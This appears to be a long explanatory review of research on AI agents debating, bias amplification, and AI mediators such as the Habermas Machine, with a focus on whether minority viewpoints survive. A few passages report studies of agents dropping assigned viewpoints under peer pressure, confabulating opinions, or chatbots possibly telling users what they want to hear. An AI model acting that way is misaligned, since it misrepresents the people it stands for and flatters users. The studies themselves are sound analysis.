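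The test for misleading sets comes closer to the real concern because it is based on the remaining facts taken together. Its weaknesses are that GPT-5 made the judgement, as it did at most other stages, and that there was no baseline. Many careful human summaries of the same length might also have counted as misleading. The rise from about a third of cases to about 60% suggests that much of what the agents cut was not padding. This rise is better evidence than the final figure because the same judge applied the same standard after each round.

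### Facts that no agent mentions

Agents in DelibTrace start by stating everything they know, but in an ordinary discussion an agent may never mention the fact that matters. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using 65 tasks modelled on experiments in which groups of people overlooked facts that only one member knew.

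In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that one town has hotels with supplies and that a bridge leads there. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, but together they do.

Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. To find the cause, Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its information in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they had failed to bring them up and often settled on an option that the shared facts supported.

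People have the same difficulty but seem to overcome more of it. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, just over half the way to the 60.4% they reached with all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, less than a third of the way to the 73.3% it reached with all the facts. Three tasks are too few for a firm comparison, and newer models may do better.

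Unlike these tasks, the basic income question has no hidden right answer, but the wheelchair user's agent could fail to mention the supplement for the same reason. It can't tell from the conversation that the others don't know about it.

### Reasons behind an unchanged answer

Reasons can disappear without changing the final answer. In medicine, agents might all recommend the same drug while giving incompatible explanations of how it works. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer 499 medical questions for which experts had written out the main points of the reasoning. After one round of debate, the agents were as accurate as agents that had voted independently, but they covered 8.6 percentage points less of the experts' reasoning.

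Debate also seemed to remove contradictions. Among agents that gave the same answer, the share of matched reasoning steps that contradicted each other fell from 14.4% to 5.4%. Yet their reasoning became slightly less similar in meaning. Wang and Yang infer that agents deleted contested steps without replacing them with shared ones.

The evidence that debate reduces contradictions is fragile because the analysis left out the 14% of questions on which the agents reached no majority after debate. If all of these counted as fully contradictory, debate would no longer appear to reduce contradictions. That assumption is extreme, but the missing questions were probably harder than the rest. The lost coverage of expert reasoning is more relevant to blandness, although it was measured by software that compares the meaning of sentences, not by doctors.

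### Sameness before anyone has spoken

If no agent would have made an argument anyway, discussion didn't cause its absence. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

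Two answers to the same request can have a similarity score of 0.8 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of randomly paired answers, which were between 0.1 and 0.2, but they note that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8.

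Even so, the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. In a new sample from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people make it today.

*Argument Collapse*, by Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), compares essays by five models with 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 debates in the *New York Times*. In 65.3% of the human essays, the main argument was one that nobody else in the same debate made, while 3.4% of the models' typical arguments were unique in this way. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility, but only two of the nine human writers did.

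The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the newspaper invited its writers and presumably wanted a range of views. A random group of residents would repeat one another more. The newspaper's selection less easily explains why people and the models gave different kinds of reasons. Even when the main argument was the same, people more often cited a particular case or a concrete measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic, while the models relied on general principles and hedged recommendations.

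Personas helped only a little. Kim and colleagues gave each model a human writer's main argument, tone and short biography, and asked for an essay from that writer's perspective. On 16 debates in which people and models shared a main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting reasons were unique, compared with 18.4% of the reasons given by one model playing the different writers.

Asking for variety helped more. When the researchers told the models to make their essays as different as possible, the five together recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. A designer therefore most needs to ask the people concerned for objections that only one of them might raise.

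Even if the wheelchair user's point survives all three rounds of debate, an AI judge choosing the best answer at the end could pick one that leaves it out. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including programs trained on human preferences, on essays with common and rare arguments. All six tended to favour the essays with common arguments, although for one of them the preference was not significant among the human essays.

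## Does discussion among AI agents make their answers fairer?

Losing some detail might be acceptable if discussion also removed prejudice from an answer. For instance, a model might assume that the wheelchair user can't follow the town's budget, then drop the assumption once another agent questions it. Two studies from 2025 found fairer outcomes after models discussed a question, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion.

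### Stereotypes

*A Multi-LLM Debiasing Framework* (Owens, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) used 5,305 multiple-choice questions about descriptions of people. In one, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a stack of papers and the other in a wheelchair, and the question is who could not understand the discussion. The right answer is always that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The bias score is the share of answers that follow a stereotype minus the share that go against it, so 0 is the ideal and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype.

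GPT-4 first answered alone. The researchers then paired it with Llama 3 70B or GPT-3.5. Each model read the other's answer, answered again and explained its choice, for up to three rounds. If the two still disagreed, the researchers used GPT-4's answer. The table shows the five groups in which GPT-4 had a bias score above 0.015 when it answered alone.

| Stereotypes about | Questions | GPT-4 alone | With Llama 3 | With GPT-3.5 |
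|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 984 | 0.217 | 0.132 | 0.159 |
| Religion | 112 | 0.196 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| Nationality | 529 | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| Physical appearance | 111 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.063 |
| Social class | 1,140 | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

The one increase, on physical appearance, amounts to about two answers. The score can also hide mistakes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Of GPT-4's 1,066 first answers to the gender questions, 106 were wrong, but its score on those questions was only 0.015. After reading Llama's answers, GPT-4 corrected 104 of the 106 errors. Across all nine groups it corrected 437 of 676 errors, but only 11 of 31 on religion. Owens and colleagues do not report how many correct answers it changed.

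They also did not test a vote or let GPT-4 reconsider alone, and a second look might have been enough to produce much of the gain. The researchers built the test from questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, so GPT-3.5 was unlikely to supply the right answers, yet pairing GPT-4 with it still brought the score closer to zero in eight of the nine groups. The paired models also had to explain their answers, while GPT-4 alone had to reply with a single letter. And because the right answer never varies, any change that made GPT-4 more reluctant to commit would look like a reduction in bias.

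### Etiquette in 75 countries

The other study, *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), has a better comparison. It gave models about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and asked whether the characters' behaviour followed local etiquette, broke it or did neither. Two small models answered, commented on each other's answers and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided.

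Ki and colleagues measured fairness by dividing a model's accuracy on each cultural group of countries by its accuracy on English-speaking countries, where the models did best. A result of 1 means equal accuracy. The table shows averages across seven small models or their 21 possible pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, without the local rule | 48.6% | 0.905 |
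| Small model alone, with the local rule | 66.9% | 0.960 |
| The same, after revising its own answer | 68.9% | 0.969 |
| Two small models debating, larger model deciding | 76.3% | 0.972 |
| Larger model alone, with the local rule | 79.2% | 0.964 |

Debate improved accuracy more than a single revision did. The debaters averaged 71.7% before the larger model ruled, about three points better than models that revised alone, and the rest of the gain came from the larger model's rulings. But the larger model alone was more accurate than nearly every debating pair, so someone who can run it has little reason to add debate for accuracy.

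For fairness between cultures, revising alone did almost as well as debate (0.969 against 0.972). Telling the model the local rule helped far more than either. The best pair of models reached 0.994, but the researchers knew it was the best only after testing all 21 pairs. They didn't test voting, and a vote between two models would have tied whenever they disagreed.

### How a slight bias can take over a group

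In both studies, the models could reach a better answer by noticing that the text didn't settle the question or by applying a rule they had been given. Discussion can work very differently when the models have nothing to check an answer against. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a physics model of how the atoms in a magnet line up.

Each agent chooses between two options, counted as +1 and −1, and m is the group's average choice. Three things determine the next choice: the agent's own bias b, its tendency to conform λ, and noise T, which Okawa equates with the models' temperature setting. If each agent sees z others, the average in the next round is, apart from a small random term,

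m(next) = tanh[(λz × m + b) / T]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero and levels off at +1 and −1. For small numbers, tanh of a number is almost the number itself, so near an even split, each round multiplies the group's imbalance by λz/T and adds a little bias. If λz/T is below 1, the imbalance carried over from earlier rounds shrinks every round, and the total stays small. If λz/T is above 1, the imbalance grows every round until the curve levels off, by which time nearly everyone agrees.

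Suppose λz is 0.6 and b is 0.03, a very slight bias. The table shows how many agents end up with the favoured option as the temperature falls.

| Temperature | λz/T | Choosing alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 52% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 52% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 54% | 94% |

An agent choosing alone is close to tossing a coin in every case, but the group goes from an even split to near-unanimity when noise falls, conformity rises, or each agent sees more of the others. The change is sharpest in very large groups with almost no bias. In groups of three to ten agents, chance makes it more gradual, though still steep.

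This differs from the model of Choi and colleagues, in which agents shift their beliefs in proportion to the answers they hear and discussion leaves the group's average belief unchanged. The agents here can overreact, turning a small majority in one round into a larger one in the next.

### Testing the threshold

Okawa tested the model on choices with no right answer. Agents picked one of two symbols, or decided whether Jane or John should get a set of tasks, such as arranging food or coordinating security. They saw the others' choices without reasons. Okawa used an external setting to push the agents towards one option by a known amount. At low temperatures, even a weak push led to near-unanimity within a few rounds, but at high temperatures it did not. Agents that saw fewer of the others also agreed less, as the equation predicts.

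Two tests were closer to real use. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each planned how to invest $10,000. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. At low temperatures, the investing agents converged on American assets and the GPT-3.5 judges converged on answers written by GPT-3.5, usually within one or two rounds. Higher temperatures weakened both biases and improved performance. However, investment performance was measured by returns over about five weeks, which is too short to show much about the quality of a portfolio.

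Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 also ended less lopsided than groups running on only one of them, because the models had different biases and responded differently to the others.

Temperature is an awkward way to test conformity, however, because copies of one model tend to give the same answer at a low temperature even if they never interact. Okawa had no comparison group of agents that answered again alone. When she fitted the equation to the choices between Jane and John, the GPT models had negative conformity: they tended to move away from the others, so conformity can't explain agreement among them. The result for agents that saw fewer others is better evidence that contact amplifies bias.

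Raising the temperature is also a limited remedy, because making the agents' choices more random can reduce gender bias without improving their reasoning. A group that assigned tasks by tossing a coin, for example, would show no gender bias.

### Whether agents have equal influence

A discussion can produce an unbiased answer even if one agent controlled it. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces measures of how much each agent influences the others. Agents rate their agreement with a statement from −2 to +2 in each round. An agent gains influence whenever another agent moves closer to the position the first agent held in the previous round. A separate model scores the moving agent's reasons from 0 to 1, and the move counts for more if the score is higher.

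The researchers turn each agent's influence into a share of the total, and calculate

asymmetry = 1 − H / log A

where A is the number of agents and H is the entropy of the shares, the same formula that Wan and colleagues use for positions. Three agents with equal shares have an asymmetry of 0. If one has 80% of the influence and the others 10% each, it is 0.42, and if one has all of it, it is 1.

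A companion measure, engagement, multiplies the size of each change of position by the quality of the reasons for it, so an agent that just copies its neighbours scores low. Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by telling agents to misbehave. When one agent acted as a dictator, the evenness of influence fell by 83% and engagement by 26%. When agents agreed without giving evidence, evenness fell by 42% and engagement by 64%. The measures can therefore help distinguish domination from imitation, at least when the misbehaviour is blatant.

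People compared pairs of debates on city planning and politics and chose the one in each pair with the better deliberation. Combined measures of the discussion process matched their choices 70–75% of the time. A measure of whether the group reached consensus matched their choices only 51–57% of the time, little better than guessing. But the instructions told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which explains some of the agreement with the process measures.

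Movement towards an agent's position also doesn't prove that the agent caused it. Often all the agents drift towards the view the model already tends to produce, and whichever agent started with that view will seem to have led the others.

In the political debates, influence was more even among seven agents (0.84, where 1 is perfectly even) than among three (0.66). Groups of different models converged more gradually than groups of one model, but influence within them was slightly less even (0.72 versus 0.78). Mixing models may therefore weaken a shared bias while giving one model more influence. Similarly, GPT-4.1 tended to prevail over Gemini in the Reddit disputes.

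Writing longer messages can also give an agent more influence. Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, found that agents that wrote long messages could monopolize a discussion, particularly when the group was summarising a text. On such tasks, agents with a central role and access to all the messages also tended to write more. Siu found that speaking more had no such effect in deliberative polls. If the wheelchair user's agent makes its point in one sentence and the others write three paragraphs each, the final summary may give that point less weight.

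### Agents that drop their viewpoints

Equal influence does little for a group of people if the agent meant to represent them stops doing so. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had GPT-3.5 play people of different nationalities discussing international relations in groups of five. They kept only agents whose first private answer matched surveys from their assigned country, and asked each agent again for its private opinion after the discussion.

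When one agent disagreed with the other four, it changed its private answer after the debate 53% of the time. The agents in the majority changed theirs 46% of the time, and agents in unanimous groups 29% of the time, so much of the change was general instability rather than deference to the majority. Almost 16% of the opinions agents gave after a debate had appeared neither in anyone's first answer nor in the discussion.

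Clearer evidence of peer pressure comes from the agents that spoke first. They often abandoned their private opinion in their opening message, when they knew the other participants' nationalities but had not heard from them. They did so more often in groups with more varied opinions. The first speaker also disproportionately influenced the group's decision, though less so when opinions were more varied.

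Some agents switched nationality as well as opinion. In about 3% of debate messages, an agent spoke as a member of another nationality, compared with 0.3% when agents were told to collaborate. Telling agents to stand by their views therefore made them less consistent. Diversity had some benefit, since the groups' decisions often differed from the most common starting opinion. These rates of switching probably overstate the problem today, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and the newer agents that Qian studied rarely changed their positions.

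### Sounding deliberative and reasoning together

Agents that keep their viewpoints may still fail to connect them. Flechtner tested this with DelibSim, a simulation introduced in *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026). Groups of five agents discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and filled in the assemblies' surveys before and after. In 660 of the 1,980 runs, the agents skipped the discussion as a control.

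DelibSim measures the quality of the agents' discussion using a program called AQuA, which gives scores from 0 to 4 for features such as giving reasons and showing respect. The agents averaged 2.94, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll.

The other is the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures meta-consensus. Participants rate statements about the issue and rank policies. For each pair of participants, the index compares the correlation between their ratings with the correlation between their rankings. It equals 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations across all pairs.

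The shop owner and the wheelchair user might have opposed concerns (c = −0.6) and opposed rankings (p = −0.5). The gap between c and p is only 0.1, so the pair scores 0.8 even though they disagree on both. Two supporters might rank the plans almost identically (p = 0.9) for unrelated reasons (c = 0.1) and score −0.6. People score high on the index when their disagreements over policy follow from their disagreements over the considerations, so a bland statement that both sides can sign would not raise the score.

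The index rose by an average of 0.099 in the human assemblies. It rose by 0.029 more among agents given detailed instructions on how to deliberate than in the control runs, but the range of uncertainty across topics includes zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The effect was negative on Swiss health care reform and begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that agents do better on practical questions than on ethically contested ones, which is plausible, though 12 topics is a small sample for finding such a pattern.

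The agents' survey answers also differed from one another only about a third as much as people's did (6.5 against 18.8 on the study's measure of distance). This is partly because most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions and a temperature of 0, but groups that mixed model families still reached only about 9.5.

In a small follow-up of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas drawn from clusters of real participants' answers. This raised the distance between the agents to 27.7, which was greater than the distance between people, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations, but their policy rankings stayed as far apart as before. In the human assemblies on the same topics, agreement rose on both, and it rose more on policies. Personas can therefore add the disagreement that identical agents lack, without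 getting them to work through it.

### When discussion reduced bias and when it amplified it

Discussion reduced bias when agents could recognise a fairer answer by looking again, either because the text plainly didn't support the stereotype or because they had been given the local rule. It also helped when the agents made different mistakes and had to explain their answers. Under these conditions, though, having one model check its own answer may provide much of the benefit with less computation.

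Bias grew when the agents shared a leaning, had no fact or rule to test it against, saw one another's choices, and chose with little randomness. Larger groups don't solve this, since in Okawa's equation each additional agent whose choice is visible adds to the pressure to conform. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so their relative importance is unknown.

The basic income question contains both kinds of problem. If one agent assumes that the wheelchair user gains from the plan, another can correct it by comparing $600 with $900. But if all six agents run on a model that slightly favours basic income, they can't detect that bias with a similar calculation.

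## Can an AI mediator find common ground among people without burying the minority?

The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the best-tested system that mediates between people. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and a series of experiments with 5,734 UK residents.

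### From opinions to a group statement

The machine usually works with groups of five, whose members never write to one another. They answer questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in these steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
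4. The system treats the predictions as ballots and holds a simulated election. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning drafts.
5. The people rank these drafts themselves, and a real vote picks one.
6. Each person privately criticises the chosen statement. The system writes new drafts from the opinions, the criticisms and the first statement, and the people vote again.
7. Each person chooses between the first statement and the revised one.

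Each question takes about 15 minutes. The cycle of criticism and revision could be repeated, but the researchers ran it only once in the experiments. Both models learned what people approve of, because the researchers had trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants rated highly and the predicting model on how participants ranked statements.

### What the voting rule does to one person in five

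Both the simulated and the real election use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that would beat each of the others head-to-head wins. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote, which is useful when a model writes 16 at once.

Suppose four residents of the invented town support the basic income as planned, and the fifth is the wheelchair user. The machine has three drafts.

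| Draft | Each of the four | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|
| A: Pay $600 and end the supplement | 1st | 3rd |
| B: Pay $600 and keep the supplement | 3rd | 1st |
| C: Support all residents fairly and affordably | 2nd | 2nd |

Draft A beats each of the others by four votes to one. The wheelchair user could rank the drafts in any order without changing the result, even though her vote counts as much as anyone's.

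A different rule could protect her by choosing the draft whose least satisfied reader is as satisfied as possible. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an essay by the machine's developers, mentions that such a rule was tried in a predecessor of the machine. Here it would choose draft C, because nobody ranks C last. That avoids the first rule's problem of burying the minority, but the resulting statement is bland.

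The wheelchair user has more influence if the others disagree. If two of the four put B first, her vote gives B a three-to-two majority over both A and C. The criticism stage can also help her, because it changes which drafts the group votes on. She might write that she would lose $300 a month, and the machine might then draft a version that lets current recipients keep the supplement. If three of the others prefer this version even slightly to A, it beats A by four to one. Her protection therefore depends on the drafting model taking up her point and on enough of the others preferring the new draft, and the voting rule guarantees neither.

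### Better than human mediators, at one task

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received some training and could earn a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The comparison is narrow because the human mediators were not professionals and this experiment left out the criticism stage. It therefore tested whether the machine or a person could write the better first statement from a set of written opinions. A professional mediator would normally ask questions and go back to the parties.

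The researchers also had 155 outsiders rate the statements. The outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the mediators' statements. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

Criticism improved the statements. In the three main groups of participants, 64–68% of choices favoured the revised statement over the first one. People might have preferred the revised statements because they had put more work into them, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but some of the new drafts ignored them. People ranked the drafts that used the criticisms above those that didn't.

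### Who moved, and towards whom

People's own views converged as well. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

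The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%, and ratings moved on average towards the side most members had started on. By Luskin and colleagues' formula, this would usually count as polarization, which deliberative polls mostly avoid. This may be because the machine gives each group a joint position to react to, whereas groups in a deliberative poll don't have to produce one.

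The revised group statements gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group. The researchers used software to place each text on a line from "no" to "yes" according to its meaning, then calculated what mix of majority and minority opinions would produce the group statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

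Tessler and colleagues take this as evidence that the machine avoids a tyranny of the majority. It shows that the statements didn't simply repeat the majority's position, but the measure can't distinguish a concession from a vague phrase. If the majority's opinions are at +1 and the minority's at −1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.28. A statement can make that move by adding the minority's condition or by saying less about what the majority wants. "Basic income offers real opportunities and also raises challenges" would probably be near 0, which would give the minority a weight of 0.5 even though the statement includes nothing the minority said.

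Endorsement ratings have a similar weakness. They show that people accept a statement but not why, and Tessler and colleagues note that someone may endorse one because the process seemed fair. A statement could leave out the wheelchair user's $300, and she might still "somewhat agree" with it because nothing in it is false. In the study by Ravi and colleagues, students' draft policies won about the same predicted support whether or not the students could hear people's reasons. The outsiders' ratings for informativeness are evidence against the worst kind of blandness, but they compare the machine only with amateur mediators. None of these measures records which facts and conditions from the original opinions survived, which Wan and colleagues did record for AI agents.

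### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a more representative sample, the researchers and the Sortition Foundation, which recruits for citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who together matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. In spring 2023 these people met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and answered nine questions in small groups, and agreement within the groups rose again.

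Because every group had the same questions, the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the minimum wage, net-zero emissions and national pride. Views on Brexit did not change.

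These shared shifts could mean that the groups found the same good arguments, or that the model's statements favoured the same side every time. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how strongly the statements leaned towards "yes" and how many people moved that way. But the estimate was slightly positive, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest influence. The test also measured only which side a statement favoured, not which arguments it included. The paper reports no comparison group for the assembly, and in other studies people have changed their answers just by taking the same survey twice.

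This resembled a citizens' assembly mainly in its membership. It had no experts and no fact-finding stage. The participants spent about three hours on nine subjects, while Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion alone.

### Approval without argument

Critics object that the machine doesn't support deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. He thinks people come to understand one another's values through friction with each other, and that a system that avoids this friction risks becoming a "consensus machine".

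Approving a statement is different from reaching agreement by argument. If the shop owner persuades the student that the tax is too high, the student has a new reason. But both can approve a sentence about "sustainable funding" without learning anything. In the machine's procedure, one person's reason reaches the others only if the drafting model includes it in its draft.

In one of the machine's own experiments, people in 75 groups read and rated one another's full opinions instead of a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Reading one another's reasons was therefore not enough to bring them together. In the groups that saw a statement, a clear synthesis may have helped people see what they had in common. But people also learn where the group stands from a text labelled as its opinion, and Sunstein's example of the gun control supporter shows how that alone can shift someone.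 The experiment can't separate these explanations, though it does suggest that the AI was not essential, because views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

Sætra also points out that the study didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. Deliberative polls measure something close to this, and Democrats and Republicans at America in One Room felt warmer towards each other afterwards. But giving opinions privately to a machine has advantages too. In Asch's experiments, people who wrote their answers down conformed much less than those who said them aloud, and a resident may find it easier to explain her disability benefits to a program than to a room of strangers.

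### Talking to an AI instead of to other people

*DeliberationBench: A Normative Benchmark for the Influence of Large Language Models on Users' Views* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, March 2026) gives some idea of what people miss when they discuss politics only with an AI system. It is unrelated to Kaushal and Singh's study of the same name, which compared ways of choosing among AI answers.

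The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult. They randomly assigned 4,088 people to talk with one of six AI models, either about a set of proposals or, as a control, about travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes. On average, the views of people who discussed policy tended to shift in the same direction as views had in the polls, while the control group showed no sign of this.

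The spread of views, measured by standard deviation, fell by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, although this rise was not clearly larger than the control group's. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

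An AI system can therefore supply arguments that shift average opinion, much as a deliberative poll does, without bringing opponents closer together. Unlike these chatbots, the Habermas Machine passes on what other participants think, and its groups did converge. The comparison with deliberative polls is indirect because it relies on data from polls held between 2019 and 2023. Testing the critics' objection would require randomly assigning people to either an AI system or a moderated discussion in which they answer one another, and neither study did this.

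### Participation, equality and quality

In a later essay, the developers defend the machine as one way to address a dilemma that Fishkin described. A democratic process should include many people, count them equally and have them think carefully about the issue, but doing all three is hard. Elections include everyone equally but don't require much thought. Online forums can give many people room for some real discussion, but a few people may dominate. Deliberative polls combine equality with careful thought, but they are hard to extend beyond a sample.

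The strongest argument Tessler, Evans and colleagues make is that an AI mediator could let more people take part. A human mediator can manage five opinions but not a thousand, so the realistic alternative to an AI mediator may be no discussion at all. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

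This arrangement could be hard on a scattered minority. If 100 of the 1,000 residents received the disability supplement and sat one to a table, their point would have to survive three rounds of drafting, and they would be outnumbered nine to one in each. Seating them together for the first round would mean their case appeared in full in at least one round. The developers have not tested the arrangement. They also warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

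On equality, the developers argue that designers can adjust the voting rule to strengthen minority voices. But equal votes are of little use if the model predicts some people's votes badly, and they acknowledge that this may happen to people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They propose letting participants see and correct their predicted votes.

They concede the most on quality. The machine wasn't designed to check facts, and a misinformed group could get a misinformed statement. They suggest adding balanced information or an AI assistant that helps people work out their position beforehand. They also accept that trust and empathy may be lost, and they describe the machine's statements as proposals for further discussion, not decisions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) reach a similar view from political theory in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They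 argue that a group has no single will for a program to find, so such statements can help people understand themselves and one another but should not bind anyone. This answers much of the critics' case, provided the council doesn't treat a 90% endorsement as a mandate.

### Several statements instead of one

A mediator can also write several statements instead of one for everyone. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to produce a short list of statements, each meant to express the whole view of a different part of the population. The statements may contradict one another.

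The method has a mathematical guarantee called balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, it matches each statement to n/k people. The guarantee is that no group of at least n/k people would all rate the same statement at or above some level, yet all be matched to statements they rate below that level.

With 100 residents and five statements, a group needs 20 members to qualify for the guarantee. Suppose 20 residents would all give 4 out of 4 to "Pay the $600 only if the supplement stays", and at most 1 to anything that the other 80 would write. A list of five statements in favour of the original plan would break the guarantee, because all 20 would rate every statement on it at most 1 when a statement they rate at 4 was possible. The Habermas Machine's voting rule does not give a fifth of the residents this guarantee.

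If only 19 residents held this view, the guarantee would not cover them and the list could leave them out. Even for a group of 20, the guarantee requires only that one member be satisfied, so a statement that disappoints the other 19 could still meet it.

The method scores a statement by the lowest rating among the n/k people who like it most. It searches for the statement with the highest score, adds it to the list, sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest. The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts people's ratings perfectly, which no model does. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, therefore prove a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as the model's errors grow.

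In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues condensed the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements, then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of them. Of the new sample, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. These are still approval ratings, but a bland statement is less likely to score highly, because people judged how fully it expressed their view rather than whether they could accept it. Fish and colleagues chose this standard because they found that if each statement covered only one aspect of a view and people could be partly represented by several, the result would be "vague, inoffensive statements".

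Boehmer and colleagues also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit, and divide the words in proportion to support. In their example, nine people share an opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would cover both views but make them look equally common. With a limit of 100 words, their rule gives the nine people 90 words and the one person ten. Ten words are enough to say "Keep the $900 supplement for disabled residents who receive it", but not to explain why. Proportional space fairly represents how many people hold each view, but an unfamiliar argument may need more words than a popular one.

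### AI summaries of public comments

Governments are more likely to use AI to summarise public comments than to hold simulated elections, and ordinary summaries carry no guarantee of fair representation. The 2025 paper *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested how well 18 models summarised 3,000 opinions on ten questions. It then looked more closely at minorities on two questions, US tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, using 1,000 new opinions on each. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

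People who thought that most Americans disagreed with them got lower scores than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen opinions differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps.

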